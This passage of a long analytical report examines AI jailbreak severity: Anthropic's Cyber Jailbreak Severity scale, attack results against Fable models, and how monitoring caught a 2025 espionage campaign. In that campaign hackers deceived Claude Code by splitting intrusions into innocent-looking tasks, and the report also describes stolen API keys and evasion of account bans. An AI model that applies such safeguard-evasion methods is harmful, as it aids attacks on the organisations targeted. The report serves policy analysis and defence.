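| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 resisted best but still gave 426 harmful answers in these two sets of attacks. These answers don't demonstrate a universal jailbreak, because each may have depended on a different prompt. Many concerned subjects that the special classifiers don't cover, such as misinformation. Both Fable models gave almost no help with writing exploits and ransomware, which the classifiers do cover.

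Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, especially against simple persuasion. Franco used a newer model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a successor can be easier to jailbreak in some areas even when its developer has improved the classifiers for the most dangerous areas.

Anthropic's assurance also became narrower. In June, it said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September, it said only that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Severity depends on more than breadth, so the September statement does not rule out a universal jailbreak that scores lower on the other factors. The UK institute also had less opportunity to look for one before launch. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute tested Mythos 5 before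 release but did not get Mythos 5.1.

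## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June 2026, Anthropic described the bypass that Amazon had reported as narrow, while officials described it as dangerous. They had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It had worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted users of Mythos. On this scale, a jailbreak receives four scores, and their sum determines its level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4.

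### What the safeguards are meant to block

How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on what it unblocks. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to separate four classes of cyber request. In July 2026, it described the classifiers' intended behaviour as follows:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
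| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware, reading logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

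Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, though Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for avoiding detection. These classifiers do not cover online fraud, cheating in games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets.

The scale puts requests to find software flaws in two classes. A request is high-risk if no other widely available model could find the flaw, and low-risk if one could. The boundary therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

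Anthropic places all these requests on a line from benign to harmful and sorts jailbreaks by how far along the line they reach. Minor jailbreaks reach only the safety margin or ambiguous requests. Anthropic usually expects narrow harmful jailbreaks to be of low to moderate severity, because their narrowness limits the attacker, and it worries most about universal ones. On June 30, it classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

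This picture shows how broadly a jailbreak works and how much it unlocks, but not who could use it. A universal jailbreak that takes a specialist months to find looks the same as one that anybody can copy from social media, so the scale adds two scores to tell them apart.

### Four scores and a level

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as well | Output at the level of a human expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
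| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

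Capability gain, the scale's term for uplift, concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A technique that produces exploits impressive to a professional hacker, but that only an experienced jailbreaker can use, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score if a jailbreak produces many answers but only a few work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick them out. Breadth matters because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a project, as in the earlier ten-step example.

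The levels are None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the highest sums count as critical. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive cyber tasks. Its example of CJS-0 is a harmless demonstration, taken from common tutorials, of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input.

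Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger, an interpretation that fits the exponential levels. For example, if every extra point on any axis doubles the danger, a jailbreak with a sum of 8 is eight times as dangerous as one with a sum of 5, because three extra points double the danger three times.

It also explains why a capability gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. If the answers don't make an attacker more capable, getting more of them, or getting them faster or more easily, doesn't help. A breadth score of zero doesn't end the scoring, because the technique still works on one vulnerability, which can be enough for an attacker.

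Someone may raise the level that comes out of the sum, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it:

- One particular output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software.
- The developer has no quick way to fix the weakness.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially worse risk.

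The one-way rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then finding reasons to reduce it. But the company can still choose low scores on the axes before adding them up.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used component of Java software. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, the flaw let hackers run almost any code on affected systems, and an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

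In two of Anthropic's three versions of the case, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and the assumption is that no other tool can find it then. The capability gain score is therefore at or near its maximum of 4. The other three scores depend on the jailbreak technique. If the technique can find only Log4Shell, its breadth score is 0. If it also takes great skill to use and a trusted reporter keeps it secret, the remaining two scores are at or near 0 as well, and the total is about 4. The maximum total is 16 if all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

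The first reason for raising a level applies when a jailbreak has revealed one of the most dangerous software flaws ever found, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. A sum of 4 out of 16 would understate the severity of such a jailbreak.

In the third version, a present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the scoring stops at CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each version, and only the tools available to everyone else change.

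The flaw itself still has the highest possible score, 10, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. ReversingLabs reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated Log4Shell, advised organisations to remain vigilant about it "for years to come". The scores don't conflict, because CVSS rates the software flaw, while CJS rates how much a jailbreak helps someone who wants to find or use it.

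### Scoring what Amazon found

Most of the information needed to score the Amazon finding is disputed or secret. The table estimates scores under the two main accounts, again assuming each axis runs from 0 to 4. A question mark means public evidence barely narrows down the score.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models gave the same answers | 4, because the technique opened Mythos's full hacking ability |
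| Breadth | Not scored | 4? |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 0 to 4? |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 to 4? |
| Result | CJS-0 | A sum between 8 and 16 |

The finding that led the government to take a commercial model offline is at the lowest level of the scale by Anthropic's account and somewhere between the middle and the very top by the officials' account.

The discoverability score is uncertain. Amazon reported its technique privately, which points to a low score, but other people may have found it too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. If several teams independently found the same technique in three days, an attacker could probably have found it as well, but the reports don't establish that the techniques were the same.

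A small disagreement over capability gain would also change the outcome. In its first outline of the scale, on June 30, Anthropic said that a jailbreak would score "low" if weaker models could do as much. "Low" could mean 1 instead of 0, in which case scoring would continue. The technique found several flaws, so its breadth score would be 1, and the sum would lie between 2 and 10.

The evidence about weaker models supports giving the answers in Amazon's report a zero for capability gain, but it doesn't settle the score for the technique that produced them. The draft defines capability gain by how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, so a grader could score only the answers already obtained and overlook what else the same technique might obtain. A better rule would require the grader to test the technique on harder tasks before recording a zero.

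### Severity falls as other models improve

Because a jailbreak's capability gain is measured against existing tools, it can fall while total harm rises. Suppose criminals using ordinary tools break into 10 companies a month, and a jailbroken model raises the number to 100. A year later, free models alone let them break into 150, and the jailbroken model raises this to 160. The jailbreak now adds only 10 break-ins a month instead of 90, so its capability gain has fallen, even though the total has risen by 60%.

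But the scale is supposed to measure the difference a jailbreak makes. Fixing this jailbreak in the second year would prevent 10 break-ins, and the developer's staff may have more urgent things to fix. The difference is the right measure for sorting incoming reports. A government that wants to know how dangerous the world has become needs the total number of break-ins, and it would learn very little about that from a run of CJS-0 findings.

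Comparing a model with its rivals causes a worse problem when the rivals also have jailbreaks. Suppose two equally capable models each have a known jailbreak. An attacker who loses access to one can switch to the other, so each jailbreak, scored separately, adds nothing to what the attacker can do and gets a zero. Fixing both would stop the attacker, but neither company's score gives it a reason to fix its own.

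This could easily happen. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Anthropic's draft sets the baseline by "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether a rival model counts with its safeguards working or bypassed. If rivals count with safeguards bypassed, the capable model with the weakest protection sets the baseline for every company. Counting them with safeguards working would keep each company responsible for its own product, but would overstate what some jailbreaks add.

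A developer can also move the baseline by itself, because each model it releases becomes one of the existing tools against which it grades later jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, named eight weaker models that could reproduce the demonstration code in Amazon's report, and five of them were its own. Including a company's own models is reasonable, since attackers can use them too, but a company that had released a dangerous model last year would rate this year's jailbreaks as less severe.

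### What a sum can hide

A single total lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. On axes running from 0 to 4, a technique that gives expert-level help with severe consequences, but works on only one vulnerability, takes rare skill and is secret, scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0, or 4. A public prompt that gives slight help with nearly every hacking task, at the first attempt, scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 13. If each point doubles the danger, the second is rated 512 times as dangerous as the first, and few security officials would agree with that if the first could shut down a bank.

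Anthropic's answer is to let the person grading a jailbreak raise its level, which works if they recognise the exception and want to use it. Publishing all four scores next to the level would be an easy improvement, because readers could then see the 4 for capability gain without having to trust the total.

Under the zero rule, a one-point difference can also move a jailbreak to the bottom of the scale. If the same public prompt scored 0 for capability gain instead of 1, its result would drop from a sum of 13 to CJS-0. The capability gain score therefore matters most, and it is also the one on which graders are most likely to disagree.

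### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic borrowed the idea of a common severity score from CVSS, which the security industry has used for nearly two decades, but it couldn't simply use CVSS itself. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) explains that the basic CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. An AI agent can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. For example, a jailbroken model that writes ransomware hasn't leaked anything or crashed, so CVSS has little to measure.

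Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that CVSS was a useful common language but a poor guide to what to fix first. The basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that considers factors like these. Security teams also use a forecast of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

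The CJS axes likewise omit whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although a grader could raise the level for that reason. They also omit what the model can access. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in the second case, but the developer who scores it may not know how each customer has set up the model. Resilient Cyber expects that many customers won't adjust the scores themselves, because most didn't do so with CVSS.

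### Who grades, and what a grade requires

Resilient Cyber also objects to the companies owning the scale, since they would be setting the standard for judging their own failures. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project, so it is not entirely independent of the companies either.

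The objection has some force here because the rule that stops scoring when a jailbreak adds no capability closely resembles Anthropic's defence in June that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic wrote its side of a dispute into the scale within weeks, so it should want somebody else to check the scale. Amazon's part in the drafting helps because it had reported the jailbreak, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

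Developers know things that outsiders don't, including how often users have tried a technique and how the developers' classifiers responded. A workable compromise would let the developer propose the scores and share the evidence with an outside body that has the power to raise them. The draft doesn't name anyone for that role.

Outside reports are another check, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argued in August that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. Anthropic had opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 in July. Without such a channel, a researcher may publish a technique instead, and publication alone raises its discoverability score to the maximum.

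No level on the scale requires a developer to withdraw a model. On June 30, Anthropic promised that for the most severe jailbreaks it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. This was the only response it spelled out, and the bar for it is very high, since Anthropic's example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic had complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft gives officials and companies shared terms for severity, but they could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-3 and still disagree about whether the model should stay online.

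Keeping the severity score separate from the response has an advantage, given what happened when agencies tied deadlines to CVSS scores. A fixed rule tying the response to the score would also have given Anthropic a strong reason to keep its scores just below the threshold. But without a rule, the next dispute could go much like the last one.

### Why biology needs a different scale

The CJS scale covers only hacking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised those safeguards separately in August. There is no common scale for comparing a jailbreak of the biology safeguards with one of the cyber safeguards.

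Adapting the scale to biology would take more than replacing the word "cyber". The capability gain axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", which suits hacking, where novices can already get a lot from public tools. In biology, much of the concern is about novices who could not otherwise make a weapon at all. Ease of weaponization would also need new wording, because a user who gets the answer still has to do laboratory work.

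Other organisations have scored jailbreaks outside cybersecurity. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a severity score from 0 to 10 and a set of tests in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. One test, about anthrax, measures how much weapons-related content an answer contains, and 0DIN accepts a submission that reaches 70%. Unlike capability gain, this test's result doesn't depend on what the attacker could find elsewhere, so it doesn't fall when other sources improve, but an answer copied from a library book could score well.

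### Adoption by December 2026

The clearest use of the scale's language so far is in Anthropic's September statement about Fable 5.1, where "critical severity" apparently means CJS-4. Anthropic was therefore grading its own model, as Resilient Cyber had feared developers would. The statement would have been consistent even with a finding of CJS-3.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a wider proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, but the Forum may not have adopted the CJS levels or the rule about zero capability gain.

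The Frontier Model Forum is a plausible place for a common rating because its members already tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, including jailbreaks. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement they signed in March 2025 to do this. With a shared scale, a company receiving a warning could see how serious the sender thought the jailbreak was. The company would still have to rescore the jailbreak for its own model, because the same technique may unlock much more prohibited help in one model than in another.

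## Monitoring and the hacking campaign run through Claude in 2025

Criminals don't report their jailbreaks, so a developer has to monitor how people use its models to find those jailbreaks and grade them. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted that some jailbreaks would succeed and said it relied on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". The best public test of that claim is a spying campaign that hackers ran through Claude in 2025, before Fable 5 existed.

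### The campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and traced it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful".

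The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. They lied to it about who they were and what the work was for, and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, much like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues had described. Once a person had chosen a target, the hackers' own software passed the tasks to Claude and tracked the results. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies.

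Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking the findings and approving the attack. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per operation.

These figures leave out the work of building the software around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this took the most human effort. People also had to check Claude's results, because it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. So the hackers saved a great deal of labour,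 but they were already skilled, and a beginner might not have managed the same thing.

### How long it took to stop

Anthropic has not published the date the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. That suggests the logs cover weeks, though some of that time may fall after detection. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that the deception had hidden the hackers for long enough to launch their campaign.

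After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Moving slowly can be justified, because banning one account can alert the attacker, who may then abandon the others before investigators find them. But ten days is a long time compared with the attacks themselves. Anthropic timed two stages of an attack, exploiting a flaw and emptying a database, and together they took Claude between three and ten hours.

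The bans also could not undo break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had handed their access to other teams after achieving the goals of the first intrusions. Those teams could carry on without Claude, and only the victims could lock them out. So for organisations already breached, the warning mattered far more than the ban. Monitoring may have spared some of the other targets, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those attacks were still under way when it stepped in.

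### What critics wanted to know

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have reached them. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Private sharing helps only companies with a sharing agreement, which a chemical manufacturer may not have.

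Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for going public but pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks the AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had reacted to the news that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Such a motive would not make the facts false, but almost all of them come from Anthropic, which had to correct one the next day. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak, when Claude had actually made thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

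Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later cases suggest a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes people with links to Chinese military research who go to some trouble to use Claude in secret, presumably because it is better than what they have. The report also partly addresses Beaumont's complaint by publishing indicators for several hacking groups.

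### From a blocked request to a ban

In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, to study what makes it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic was worried because the work was to take place at a military institute, so it investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about it.

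Investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and notified governments and the other AI companies affected. It does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

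The classifier blocked the request, which also led investigators to users they had not known about. If a jailbreak had got the request past the classifier, they would have needed some other sign to find those users. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of activity and for accounts that share network infrastructure, and tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can ban the whole group at once.

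The company then uses what it finds to improve its safeguards. After the 2025 campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks early. Real attacks are useful training examples for a classifier otherwise trained mostly on synthetic ones, but a defence trained on one attack may still miss the next version of it.

The platform's operator was back within days of the bans, and within weeks was developing the platform again through subscriptions under new identities. Monitoring also doesn't find everything by itself. Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after an outside research project, All Eyes on Wagner, tipped it off.

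### Thirty days of conversations

The biology platform hid its users' requests by sending them through a service with zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep prompts and answers. Many businesses have good reasons to use this arrangement, but it leaves investigators with no records to compare.

The 30-day retention rule for the Fable and Mythos models is meant to close this gap. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who tries hundreds of variations of one prompt until one works. Stolen accounts are another reason for the rule, because a thief's requests may look odd only when compared with the owner's usual ones.

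The retention rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it was a serious change for businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that it overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data meant notifying their own clients and updating contracts. Some also work under strict rules about who may read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Companies that couldn't accept retention had to stay with older, weaker models.

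To limit the intrusion on users' privacy, Anthropic bars all staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access.

Under the system planned for businesses that still objected, Anthropic's software would scan conversations in the customer's cloud account and send any warning to the customer's staff. That should work well for a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but if the customer were the attacker, the warning would go to the attacker. How well the system works therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic chooses who gets this option.

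Until that system is ready, the real-time classifiers still check the traffic of customers who have no retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. But if a thief stole such a customer's credentials and jailbroke the model, which is one of the strongest available to the public, nobody could review the conversations afterward.

The retention rule also doesn't apply to Anthropic's other models, which were involved in all but one of the misuse cases in the 2026 report. Thirty days is short, too, since one hacking campaign in that report lasted a month and a patient spy could spread the work over several months.

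### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage.

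Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. That small group scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The 2025 spies received the maximum risk score of 100, although they used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They differed from those accounts in having software that linked the techniques into a single operation. A system that only counted the kinds of suspicious request would have ranked them somewhere in the middle. This is good evidence for storing conversations long enough to follow a sequence of events, which Anthropic says it is now developing ways to detect.

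The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but accept that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise, with no change in the mix of attackers, if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. The researchers also included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, so the sample doesn't represent all banned users or those who were never caught. And they don't report how long the accounts were active before the bans, which would be the most useful figure for judging the monitoring.

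### Stolen keys and other providers

Hackers increasingly use other people's accounts. A company's software connects to Claude with an API key, a secret code used to identify and bill the company. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking hacktivist ran an entire campaign with stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and news media. In both cases the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

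These attacks were also fast. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company within hours, and from a single stolen credential to full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes days to find an attacker is too slow to protect victims like these, although it can still protect later ones.

Persistence can also defeat account bans. Since early 2025, OpenAI has drawn attention to illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on a competitor's answers, and Google published a tracker of such attacks in 2026. The largest case Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, the traffic moved to another. The daily peak was just under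 3 million exchanges, so the operation must have run for at least 50 days. Distillation needn't involve dangerous requests, but this case shows how long a well-funded organisation can keep operating while a developer tries to ban it.

Others switch to different models. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. Fable's safeguards worked in this case, but no single developer can see everything such a user does. Someone who switches to an open-weight model on their own computers escapes monitoring altogether.

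Anthropic found no hacking through Fable or Mythos in the nine months its 2026 report covers. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about a quarter of that time, and the finding can't include any hacking that Anthropic didn't notice.

### Many steps or one answer

Monitoring is most likely to work against harm that takes a long time to carry out. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Michael Coates, a former chief information security officer, described an intrusion as a series of steps in which the attacker has to study the target, break in, keep control and then steal or change something. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers look for the steps that slow attackers most and concentrate their safeguards there.

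Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of exposing an attacker after each answer. An attacker who needs thirty answers has a less than 5% chance of getting them all before being exposed, and one who needs ten has a 39% chance. An attacker who needs only one answer always gets it, even if monitoring is perfect, because monitoring can only examine answers the model has already given.

In biology, one answer or session may be enough. A customer of an account reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the research was dual use and focused on weakening the virus. Banning the reseller afterwards couldn't remove the document from the customer's possession.

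But some biological projects take longer. Another researcher, planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers had confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Sharma and colleagues argued that a novice needs help at almost every stage, which would give monitoring many chances to detect misuse. An expert who needs help with only one part is a greater worry because monitoring would have fewer chances.

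A single answer can also be enough to help a hacker. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. When the group was banned, it kept whatever it had found. A software maker can repair a flaw once it learns of it, and the attacker's discovery then loses most of its value, but there is no comparable repair for a method of making a virus more dangerous.

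Laboratory work is slow, so a warning might still arrive in time for somebody to prevent the harm. But Anthropic can only close accounts and pass on what it knows. Several of the researchers in its biology cases had state support, and a government that is paying for the work may not want to stop it.

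## Vetted access to Mythos and the release of open weights

A developer has more control over misuse if it decides who can use a model before giving anyone access, an arrangement known as vetted access. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations whose identity and purpose it had checked. In November, Moonshot, a Chinese company, instead published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the learned numbers that anyone can download and run. Neither company relied on safeguards that withstand jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted its vetted users to do work that safeguards would have blocked, and people who download a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

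### Who got Mythos and on what terms

Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company had no safeguards strong enough for a public release. Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

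In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

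Mythos 5 followed a week later under the same restrictions, and its users lost access for at least two weeks when the government suspended both new models. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme, which had given security professionals weaker safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include the current Mythos model.

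| Tier | Work it allows | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and proven researchers, including individuals |
| Red Team | Also authorised penetration testing | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, with the fewest restrictions | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government |

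Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must say who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. The terms let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access later. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police, and about places where a government could force a user to hand over access.

Users in the Defense tier have until December 15, 2026 to stop using API keys. Until then, each key expires after seven days. Under that limit, the criminals who used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new key at least twice. The rules on stored data are weaker. Anthropic normally requires data retention, but customers already exempt from it on Fable or Mythos can stay exempt in this programme. Some customers therefore have weaker safeguards and no stored conversations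 to review.

Since August, Anthropic has also offered business customers a service in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access, because the customer can't steer the model towards writing an attack. It should also stop most jailbreaks, since customers have almost nowhere to enter a prompt. But an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's code. The service is meant for code that customers own, so its safety depends partly on whether Anthropic can tell who owns the code.

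### How OpenAI's programme differs

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced a much larger expansion of its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to be more permissive about security work.

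OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk, and approval isn't automatic. It has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access and divided it into Blue and Red tiers. Individuals must verify their identity and protect their accounts with hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief can't copy over the internet.

Anthropic started with a few large organisations, while OpenAI opened its programme to many people who could prove their identity. The difference made some sense at the time, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, so OpenAI's model was probably less dangerous. OpenAI's approach reaches the freelance researchers who find many software flaws and the small firms that look after local hospitals' networks. Its weakness is that an identity check reveals little about a person's intentions,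 whereas a large company has a reputation to protect and lawyers to help protect it. By October, Anthropic had moved some way towards OpenAI's approach by accepting individuals in its lowest tier.

### What defenders found

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws before Anthropic announced the project.

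By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

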